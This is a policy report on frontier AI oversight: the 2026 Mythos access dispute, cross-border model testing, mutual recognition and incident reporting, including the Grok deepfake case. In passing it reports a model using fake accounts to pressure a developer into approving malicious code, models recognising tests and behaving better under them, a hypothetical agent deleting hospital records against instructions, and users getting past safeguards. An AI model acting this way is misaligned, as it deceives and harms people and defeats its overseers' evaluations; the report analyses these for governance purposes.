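- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of its hacking ability. About 200 organisations, including the US government, eventually had access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.
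- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It shut both models down for everyone. Constantin reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview.
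- **26 June:** Anthropic said it was restoring Mythos 5 for certain US organisations, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models.
- **1 September:** Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only. News that AISI had not received it for testing came about a week later.
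- **10 September:** An EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA now had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had already released its successor.
- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.
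- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped this request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).
- **9 November:** Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which AISI had tested beforehand.

### What the parties said

The US government cited national security as its reason for the June order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued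 that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, practically no company could release a new one.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that argument. But it had received only verbal evidence from the government when it wrote the statement, so outsiders could not compare the two cases.

Accounts of the September decision differ on who was responsible. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Anthropic's announcement gave no reason, but said it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". Britain's Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

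The Politico report two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), attributed more of the responsibility to the White House. Stan reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment to at least one news outlet. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

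It is unclear how long the policy had existed. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, the same week that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The US government may have already finished with Astra, or officials may have applied the rule less consistently than the one who spoke to Politico suggested. Reports of the October reversal are also second-hand, and neither the administration nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 is better evidence that access had resumed.

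Securing American systems first makes some sense, because a leak from a foreign tester could give attackers the model before American hospitals and banks were ready. But British hospitals use much of the same software. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, also launched publicly the same day, so AISI had no chance to test those weights with looser safeguards beforehand.

### What the dispute revealed about access

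AISI is among the world's best-funded government testers, yet it lost access to Mythos 5.1 without anyone breaking a contract or a law. A voluntary arrangement between a company and a foreign government also depends on the company's home government.

"Voluntary" is also a poor description of American companies' position. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI executives said at the time that the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In July, two people told CNBC that the government was deciding who could have early access to the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access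 to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes the White House's response that it does not approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because a company that has just seen a competitor receive an export order may treat a request as an instruction.

Export law is poorly suited to making a model safer. The June order divided people by nationality, so it blocked a Kenyan nurse and a European government tester alike. Most services don't know their users' nationalities, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check. The shutdown that followed also cut off Americans. An exemption for named government testers would let allies keep examining a model during a ban and help determine when the danger had passed.

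Countries without an institute had even less say. Peru, for example, is not in the Network and has no agreement like AISI's. It can still benefit when Glasswing partners repair software its banks use, if the banks install the updates, but nobody had a duty to warn Peru about what Mythos could do. Even the EU, with its large market and legal powers, got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), so a smaller country would probably wait longer.

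### Four ways to share access

Governments could organise testing in at least four ways.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who would have tested Mythos 5.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country only | Fast, with few people who could leak secrets | Everyone else depends on one government | The United States |
| Small group of testers | Independent second opinions | Outsiders depend on the group | The United States, Britain and perhaps the EU |
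| Right of access for every market | No country needs another's permission | Slow or hard to keep secret | Any country where Anthropic sells the model |
| One joint test team | Small countries can contribute without a full institute | Members may withhold their most secret tests | Experts from several countries, working together |

Testing a model only in its home country is simplest for the provider, and the home government can act quickly if it finds something dangerous. But that government may also want its companies to beat foreign rivals, or want the model for its own intelligence agencies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Mythos 5.1 decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. Other countries would face the same problem if Chinese models were tested only in China.

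A second tester can also challenge the provider's explanation of a result. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement would be reassuring if it came from better training, but not if the models had become better at recognising tests. The public might have heard only one explanation if Anthropic alone had studied the question.

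In principle, the fairest design gives every country where a model is on sale the right to test it, but the tests would have to run at the same time. If the Network's ten members each took 30 days in turn, they would need 300 days, and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69. Testing in parallel avoids the delay but puts more secrets at risk. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking something serious about a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten teams and about 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, and some countries would be much more careful than others, but the risk grows with the number of teams. Many countries also have nobody who could use the access.

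A joint team could include a Kenyan expert on mobile-money fraud and a Peruvian doctor without requiring Kenya or Peru to build a full institute. The Network has worked this way before, though its ten-language test used models that anyone could already download. Joint testing would be harder with an unreleased model, because intelligence agencies are unlikely to share their best test questions about weapons with ten governments, and an export order that bars foreign nationals could suddenly exclude most of the team.

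The best arrangement is probably a mixture of separate and joint testing. A small group of trusted governments could run the weapons and hacking tests in parallel, each with its own secret questions, while a joint team tested for fraud, medical errors, self-harm and other harms where testing needs less secrecy and more local knowledge. The small group would need a written duty to warn other countries of serious dangers. Without it, the group would protect its own members first, and other countries might not be warned.

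### Whether testing should be compulsory

The Mythos dispute is a good argument for making testing compulsory. Voluntary access can end just when a model becomes dangerous enough to need an independent check. Voluntary testing also puts a cooperative company at a disadvantage if its rivals skip the tests and launch sooner. The US government has shown that it will intervene in releases even without a testing law, so companies may be better off with published rules than with sudden interventions. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

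The strongest argument against compulsory testing is that a government could abuse it, for example by delaying a model because the company criticised the president or because the model's answers about an election displeased him. A test can also give false reassurance, since a model may recognise it or have a flaw that nobody looked for. If testing could begin only when a model was otherwise ready, a 30-day delay would take up more than 40% of the time between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and defenders would wait as long as attackers. Companies with large legal departments would cope better than start-ups.

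Government testers may not be able to keep up with new models, because the American centre and the EU's evaluation unit are both small. If every model had to wait for their tests, a queue could form, and officials would be under pressure to approve models they had hardly examined.

But a law could make testing compulsory without requiring government approval for each release. Providers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, would have to give named testers access for a fixed period, and could then release the model unless the government used a separate power to stop them. To use that power, officials would have to give written reasons that the company could challenge quickly in court, with any secret evidence shown to a judge. The release would go ahead even if the testers hadn't finished in time, so a government couldn't block a model by understaffing the testing centre.

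A law like this would work best in the United States, where many of the leading providers are. Kenya could pass the same law, but a provider might decide not to launch there. American legislators could include foreign testers in their law, so that AISI's access no longer depended on a request from the White House.

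## Accepting another country's test results

Most countries will never test an unreleased frontier model themselves, and those able to do so would gain little from repeating every test Britain or the United States has already run. Other industries routinely rely on foreign tests. A Korean regulator can accept a British safety report on an electric kettle without knowing anyone at the laboratory, because other organisations have checked the laboratory's work.

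### From the laboratory to a foreign regulator

For the kettle, the chain has five links:

1. A technical standard describes how to test a kettle, so that any good laboratory should get the same result.
2. A laboratory shows that it has the staff and equipment to follow the method. The usual yardstick is ISO/IEC 17025, from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards.
3. An accreditor, in Britain usually UKAS, inspects the laboratory and watches it work.
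4. UKAS and its Korean counterpart, KOLAS, belong to an international arrangement in which accreditors inspect one another and treat one another's laboratories as competent.
5. The Korean regulator accepts the British report.

The accreditors' arrangement doesn't bind the regulator, which can still insist on a test in Korea. Frontier AI has gaps much earlier in the chain:

| Link | What exists for frontier AI | What is missing |
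|---|---|---|
| Written method | Shared guidance on automated capability tests | Agreed methods for safeguards, agents and most everyday harms |
| Competent laboratory | Government institutes and a few private testers | A common way to show that they are competent |
| Accreditor | National accreditors for other kinds of testing | An agreed set of skills to check |
| Agreement between accreditors | A general one for laboratories | Anything specific to frontier safety tests |
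| Regulator that accepts the result | Regulators that can read a foreign report if they wish | A duty to accept one |

Some governments have begun to set up accreditation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that companies in these jurisdictions mostly check themselves, but that draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Dubai's financial centre has the most explicit system for outside certification, overseen by its data protection commissioner. The survey also found that governments tend to name the kinds of test they want without setting thresholds, so a country that accepts a British test result may have no pass mark to compare it with.

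*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme specifically for frontier auditors. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add specialities. The paper also recommends that auditing be legitimate in several jurisdictions, so that no single government can capture it. The White House's intervention in AISI's access to new models makes such capture a practical concern.

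### The Network's guidance and the slower standards bodies

The closest thing to a shared method is *Best Practice* (2026), which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. It covers automated tests, mainly of capability, and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

Much of the advice would help a foreign regulator judge a result. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure before they start, record the exact model version and settings, and keep full logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's verdicts. They should also note whether the safeguards were on, and check whether the hosting company has degraded the model, for example by compressing its weights to save money.

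Evaluators often tune their prompts to get a model's best performance. If they then report the score on the same questions, it will be too high. The Network suggests using roughly 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score, which makes the result less biased but also less precise. If a tester keeps 250 of 1,000 questions for the final score, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the full set.

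Two careful institutes could still get different scores, because the Network wants them to grade answers in the same way but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best. Its guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, human uplift and how models tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. Britain and South Korea could therefore follow the guidance in full and still disagree about whether a model is safe to sell. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI.

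ISO and IEC already have standards that companies can use, but these mostly concern how a company is run. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, based on ISO 31000, a general standard for any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and auditors can certify a company against it. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025. It is evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and reviews its work, but an auditor can grant it without finding out whether the company's latest model helps people make weapons.

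*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared such standards with the safety frameworks of five leading AI companies. The company frameworks named specific dangers and the tests that would reveal them, but often did not justify their thresholds. The standards had clearer definitions and more systematic procedures but were too abstract for frontier models. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years. If Anthropic kept replacing models as quickly as it replaced Mythos 5.1, it would release about 26 between reviews. A standard could still last five years if it covered sampling, grading and record-keeping, and left the test questions to a list that experts update every few weeks.

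European standards have been slow too. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows a standard the Commission has approved is presumed to comply. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation that October, and the delays were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. These standards cover only high-risk systems. Developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists.

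The EU AI Act allows foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for tests of general-purpose models.

### Security products

The Common Criteria are a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, a national body certifies it, and the other members of the agreement recognise the certificate. Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had become the 36th participant, joining as a "certificate consuming" member, which accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. Peru has no institute of its own, so it could use the same arrangement for frontier AI.

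Members accept one another's evaluations only at the two lowest of seven levels of scrutiny, unless the product was evaluated against requirements that members wrote together. They can refuse a certificate that conflicts with their own laws, and accepting one doesn't oblige them to buy the product. Governments are least willing to rely on one another for the deepest evaluations, and they will probably be just as reluctant with tests of AI models' weapons capabilities.

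A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If the developer makes a small change, it can explain why security is unaffected and ask the certifier to extend the certificate, but a big change needs a new evaluation. This works for a firewall because a reviewer can read the changed code. When a provider retrains a model, millions of parameters may change slightly, and nobody can tell from the parameters which answers will be different. An AI certificate would therefore have to expire whenever the weights change.

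The agreement offers no help with language. A firewall blocks the same traffic whether its owner speaks English or Korean.

### Medical devices

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of manufacturers. An approved auditing organisation visits a company once and checks it against all five countries' requirements. The FDA page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the EU and Britain as observers, and South Korea and Kenya as affiliate members. The regulators decided that the approach worked after a three-year pilot.

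The shared audit replaces only part of each regulator's work. The American regulator, the FDA, accepts the audit report instead of a routine inspection, but according to its *Use of MDSAP*, it continues its other inspections. For example, it can still visit a factory after complaints about a device. The audit also doesn't approve the device itself.

Auditing a provider's procedures suits a product that changes every month, because the procedures change more slowly than the models. One audit could check how a company protects its weights, who can stop a release and whether staff followed the company's safety framework. The EU's AI Office, California and the Korean ministry all have an interest in those questions and could share the audit's findings. The auditor could also check whether the company employs Korean annotators and holds back features that fail in Korean. But a well-run company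 can still release a bad model, so the audit could replace only repeated inspections, and governments would still need to test the model.

### Cars

Under a 1958 UN agreement, many countries accept one another's approvals of vehicles and parts. Under the current rules, if Germany approves a headlamp under a UN regulation that Japan also applies, Japan must allow the headlamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" (United Nations, 2016).

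This is the strongest form of recognition in the three industries, and it comes with several protections:

- A country can choose which UN regulations it applies, and can stop applying one after giving a year's notice.
- An authority must, on request, tell other members which approvals it has refused or withdrawn, and send them the information behind a decision.
- A country that finds a faulty product tells the authority that approved it. If the product breaks the technical requirements, members can ban its sale until the manufacturer fixes it.
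- The approving authority normally has to withdraw the approval if the fault remains after three months.

The United States has not joined this agreement, and a German approval doesn't make a car legal there. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, issues no approvals. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency has tested some of them for compliance since 1968. The 1958 agreement does recognise self-certification as an alternative to government approval, according to *The 58 Agreement* (2015) by OICA, the car makers' association.

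Frontier AI has a similar split, with American providers mostly judging their own models and China checking chatbots before they launch. The recent rules on self-driving cars suggest that countries with different systems can still share evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules, one for the 1958 agreement and one for a separate agreement that includes the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States supported them.

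The new rules depend less on fixed tests than most vehicle rules do. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A provider might make a similar written argument about a frontier model, with the same weakness that approval authorities in two countries can read the same argument and disagree.

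The rules took about ten years to write, and the version with mutual recognition isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July, which gives them until the end of January 2027 to object. More than a fifth would have to object to block it. China also told the forum that its national rules would add more detailed requirements.

Of these products, self-driving cars are the most like a multilingual chatbot. A car that drives well in Germany has to keep left and understand Japanese signs in Japan, so it needs local testing even if its software is the same. But local tests can't cover a chatbot as completely, because a regulator can list a country's traffic rules but not every way a Korean teenager might hint at suicide.

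### Microsoft's proposal

In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft asks governments to make their tests of frontier models compatible. Governments would agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and run joint exercises. They could then recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent".

A compatible specification might fix the number of attempts a model gets at each hacking task and require testers to switch off the safeguards. An evidence standard might require logs and margins of error. To qualify, an evaluator might have to find a fault deliberately planted in a test model. Governments would need to agree on details like these before the term "equivalent" had much meaning.

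Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that the American and British bodies would help test its frontier models. Because it sells AI services around the world, it would save time and money if other countries accepted the results. It also wants governments to build on emerging industry practices, which could make companies' existing habits the official standard.

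That doesn't make it a bad idea. Microsoft also wants governments to be required to test the most advanced models before release. This would constrain its own business, though it might burden smaller rivals more. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference also calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations and produce comparable evidence. Chinese and American companies contributed separately to these two documents, so there may be some room for agreement on methods even while China remains outside the Network.

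### What could go wrong

If every country accepts every other country's tests, providers will look for the easiest tester. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model, and a provider tries them in turn until one does. If the laboratories' mistakes are independent, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Providers should have to disclose every test they have started, including those they abandoned. Testers should also be able to see one another's refusals, as they can under the vehicle agreement.

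The Volkswagen scandal shows why a country should keep some ability to check for itself. The company's diesel cars had European approvals, but their software detected the conditions of an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Researchers found the excess pollution by driving the cars on American roads, and US regulators forced the company to admit the cause in 2015. Frontier models can also detect tests, even though nobody programmed them to. If a model detects Britain's test and behaves more safely as a result, every country that relies on the British result will overestimate the model's safety. A Korean test with different questions might reveal the unsafe behaviour.

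Governments may also fear losing control over what goes on sale. They can keep most of that control by accepting another country's test results but deciding for themselves whether to approve the model. Kenya, for example, could apply its own pass mark to British results and suspend the model if local doctors found that it performed worse than in the British tests. But a small country may struggle in practice to reject a model that Britain has called safe, especially if the provider can accuse it of protectionism.

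Secret tests are the hardest to share. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results, with an exception for sensitive material such as weapons questions and jailbreak methods. But if the United States reports only that a model passed its classified hacking test, Kenya can't tell whether the test was any good.

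Governments could reduce this problem by having each institute run its secret questions on the same ten older models and share only the scores. If the American and British tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's result on a new model. The comparison wouldn't show whether both tests had missed the same danger, and the institutes would need to repeat it as models improved.

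A public record would help countries outside such exchanges. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests that institutes keep a joint register of which safety claims they have audited, who audited each one and under what restrictions. An entry might state that AISI tested a model's hacking ability in English for ten days with the safeguards off. That would at least stop a provider from presenting the result as proof that its Korean app is safe for children.

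### A British-tested model enters the Korean market

Imagine that AISI has tested an American company's new chatbot, in English, and that the company wants to offer it in South Korea with a feature for making payments. The model is above Korea's compute threshold, so the company has to send the results of its risk assessment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The company could use the British findings in its submission as follows:

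| British finding | In Korea | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to find and exploit software flaws, safeguards off | Reuse | The weights are the same, and Korean organisations use much of the same software |
| Ability to help make biological weapons, safeguards off | Reuse | The biology doesn't change, though Britain may share only a summary |
| Tendency to break rules when working as an agent | Reuse in part | Korean instructions and payment tools could change its behaviour |
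| Resistance to jailbreaks | Keep the English result and repeat in Korean | Attackers can use either language, and some attacks work only in one |
| Medical advice | Reuse in part | Doses are the same, but drug names and emergency numbers differ |
| Response to suicidal users | Repeat | Hints depend on language and culture, and helplines are local |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Repeat | Some models refuse more often in Korean |
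| Accuracy of the AI judge | Repeat | A judge that works in English may miss harmful Korean answers |
| Labels and notices | New check | Britain had no reason to test for Korean legal requirements |

The company would also have to show that it was selling the same model that AISI tested. AISI may have tested an early version, or the company may run a compressed copy in Korea to reduce costs. Korea's AI safety institute could rerun 100 randomly chosen questions from the tests that Britain is willing to share. If the model scored 90% in Britain, it should normally score between about 84% and 96% in Korea. A score of 75% would be a reason to stop and find out what had changed.

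Some of the British findings would stay valid longer than others. If the company rewrote the app's Korean instructions a month later, the results from tests without safeguards would still hold, but the company would need to recheck how the chatbot handles suicidal users. If it replaced the weights, it would also need new capability results from Britain. The Korean institute would have to repeat its own tests in both cases, so it needs a permanent team of Korean-speaking testers even if it never writes a question about biological weapons.

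## Responding to harm after release

Some harms will reach users no matter how many governments test a model before release. The provider should then detect the harm, judge how severe it is, notify the authorities, limit the damage, correct the cause, tell users and report what it learned. The order can change. If people are in danger, for example, the provider should switch off the faulty feature before notifying anyone.

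### From the first complaint to the final report

A provider's own monitoring won't detect everything. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the EU Code's rules, under which providers must also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easy for users and business customers to report harm. If the complaint form is only in English, many of the people whose languages were left out of testing won't be able to use it.

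The severity of a harm depends on how badly people are hurt, how many are hurt, whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone can undo it. One report from a nurse in Nairobi that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose for a child may be more urgent than 10,000 reports of rude answers, because other parents may have received the same advice.

A provider that overwrites a faulty model or changes its filters to limit the damage may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, such evidence is often scattered and short-lived, so the Commission expects providers to keep records before an incident occurs. The law firm Freshfields explains that providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before they alter a system in ways that could affect later analysis. The practical answer is to save a copy of the model, instructions,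 filters and logs before switching the feature off.

Correcting the cause of a harmful answer takes longer than blocking the answer. A new filter can stop a known bad answer within hours, but the model may give the same advice when a user words the question differently. The provider should rerun the relevant tests in every language before it restores any feature it has disabled.

The people who got the bad answer also need to know it was wrong. The Code lists what a provider must tell officials, but the list doesn't include a message to affected users. A parent who was told the wrong dose needs the right one, sent directly and in the language of the original conversation.

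Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear punishment. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The public may learn little from the reports, since they go to officials. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

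### Four sets of deadlines for one incident

Counsel Stack reproduces California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* compares them with New York's shorter deadline. India's figure comes from a single order to X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok, rather than a standing rule for AI incidents. The Standard's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* describes the order. However, India's cybersecurity agency has required companies since 2022 to report many cyber incidents within six hours.

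| | What the provider must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
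| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| India | Whatever the IT ministry orders | 72 hours, in the order to X |

The American laws cover fewer events than the Code. California's "critical safety incidents" include catastrophes and cases in which a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Bad medical advice from a model normally doesn't count, even if a patient dies, but the Code requires the provider to report such a death within ten days.

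In a hypothetical case, an American provider updates an AI agent that hospitals use for paperwork. The agent ignores its instructions and deletes patient records and their backups at hospitals in Lyon, Los Angeles, Buffalo and Chennai. Doctors can no longer check allergies, and a patient in Lyon dies. The provider learns of its agent's role at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, while other hospitals are still using it.

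| Latest date | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 am | Warn a suitable authority, such as the police, under California's 24-hour rule |
| Wednesday 3 March | Send the EU's AI Office a first report |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | Report to New York |
| Saturday 6 March | Answer India's IT ministry, if it sends a 72-hour order on 3 March |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services |
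| Wednesday 31 March | Update the AI Office, if the incident is still unresolved |
| 60 days after the incident ends | Send the AI Office a final report |

If the hospitals could restore their records, the disruption would not be irreversible. The first EU deadline would then probably move to five days if the deletion counted as a cybersecurity breach. If it did not, the deadline would probably be ten days because of the death.

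A developer could base all its first reports on one document. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under the Code, the provider also reports the harm, the chain of events and its response, but it can submit the root cause analysis later.

None of these deadlines requires the provider to warn Kenya, so they don't help a hospital in Nairobi that uses the same agent. The provider should therefore alert every customer on the first day. Most of the deadlines also start only when the provider discovers the incident or its model's role in it, so a company that monitors its products badly gets more time.

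Regulators can also learn of an incident only when the public does. After two OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the Italian lawmaker Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage") reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

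His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code. A company has five days to report a serious breach, so it can publish a blog post before its report is due. The Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone, because its powers began days later, as Stan pointed out. But a short message to the AI Office before the post went up would have taken OpenAI almost no effort and given officials time to ask whether other European companies were in danger.

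### What Grok allowed

The sexualised images people made with Grok caused harm on a much larger scale. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering images and videos with Grok. Users soon found that they could get Grok to undress real people in photos with a short written request.

Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images of adults and minors, mainly women and girls, some in violent or humiliating scenes. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate based on a sample.

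Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports, however, that Australia's eSafety said the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. Both findings can be right, because the researchers counted sexualised images of children across a huge collection, while eSafety applied a legal definition to a few examples. The difference matters for a provider that blocks only what is illegal in each country.

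xAI and X were badly prepared. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was heading for an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belonged in those reports because it was either part of X or closely connected to it.

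### How governments and xAI responded

India's order to X on 2 January 2026 also required the company to take down obscene images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). Brazil's government and federal prosecutors gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from spreading fake sexualised content, as The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reported.

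Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by other authorities, including the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes were insufficient (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

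xAI had made those changes in stages. It first limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse them but left the abuse possible. On 14 January it announced tighter limits. X blocked edits that showed real people in revealing clothing everywhere, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. For newly generated images of people in revealing clothing, xAI blocked users by location, in "jurisdictions where it's illegal". It didn't name them.

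Without a list of countries, a woman in Kenya could not tell whether the block applied there, and regulators could not easily check it. The block also depended on where the user was, not where the person in the picture lived, so a user in a country without a ban could still make an image of a woman in Jakarta.

In June, after the changes, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) ("Despite its promises, Grok continues to host non-consensual sexual deepfakes") adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. In a filing for its stock market launch, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

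Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it had misled consumers about safety and given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get around its protections, and that it had promptly tightened those protections. But in January many of these people had needed only a short request. In July xAI sued a user over such images.

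xAI also reports suspected abuse to the American centre for missing and exploited children. The centre said that more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information, as Dupré notes. A provider can therefore notify the authorities on time and still give them nothing they can act on.

So far, the clearest official results have been blocks, orders and Canada's finding, not fines. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches of the Digital Services Act. Its Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images began to spread.

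### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two conditions under which a provider breaks the law:

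- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The second condition is the relevant one for a general product like Grok. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, trained refusals, filters and a way to report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them.

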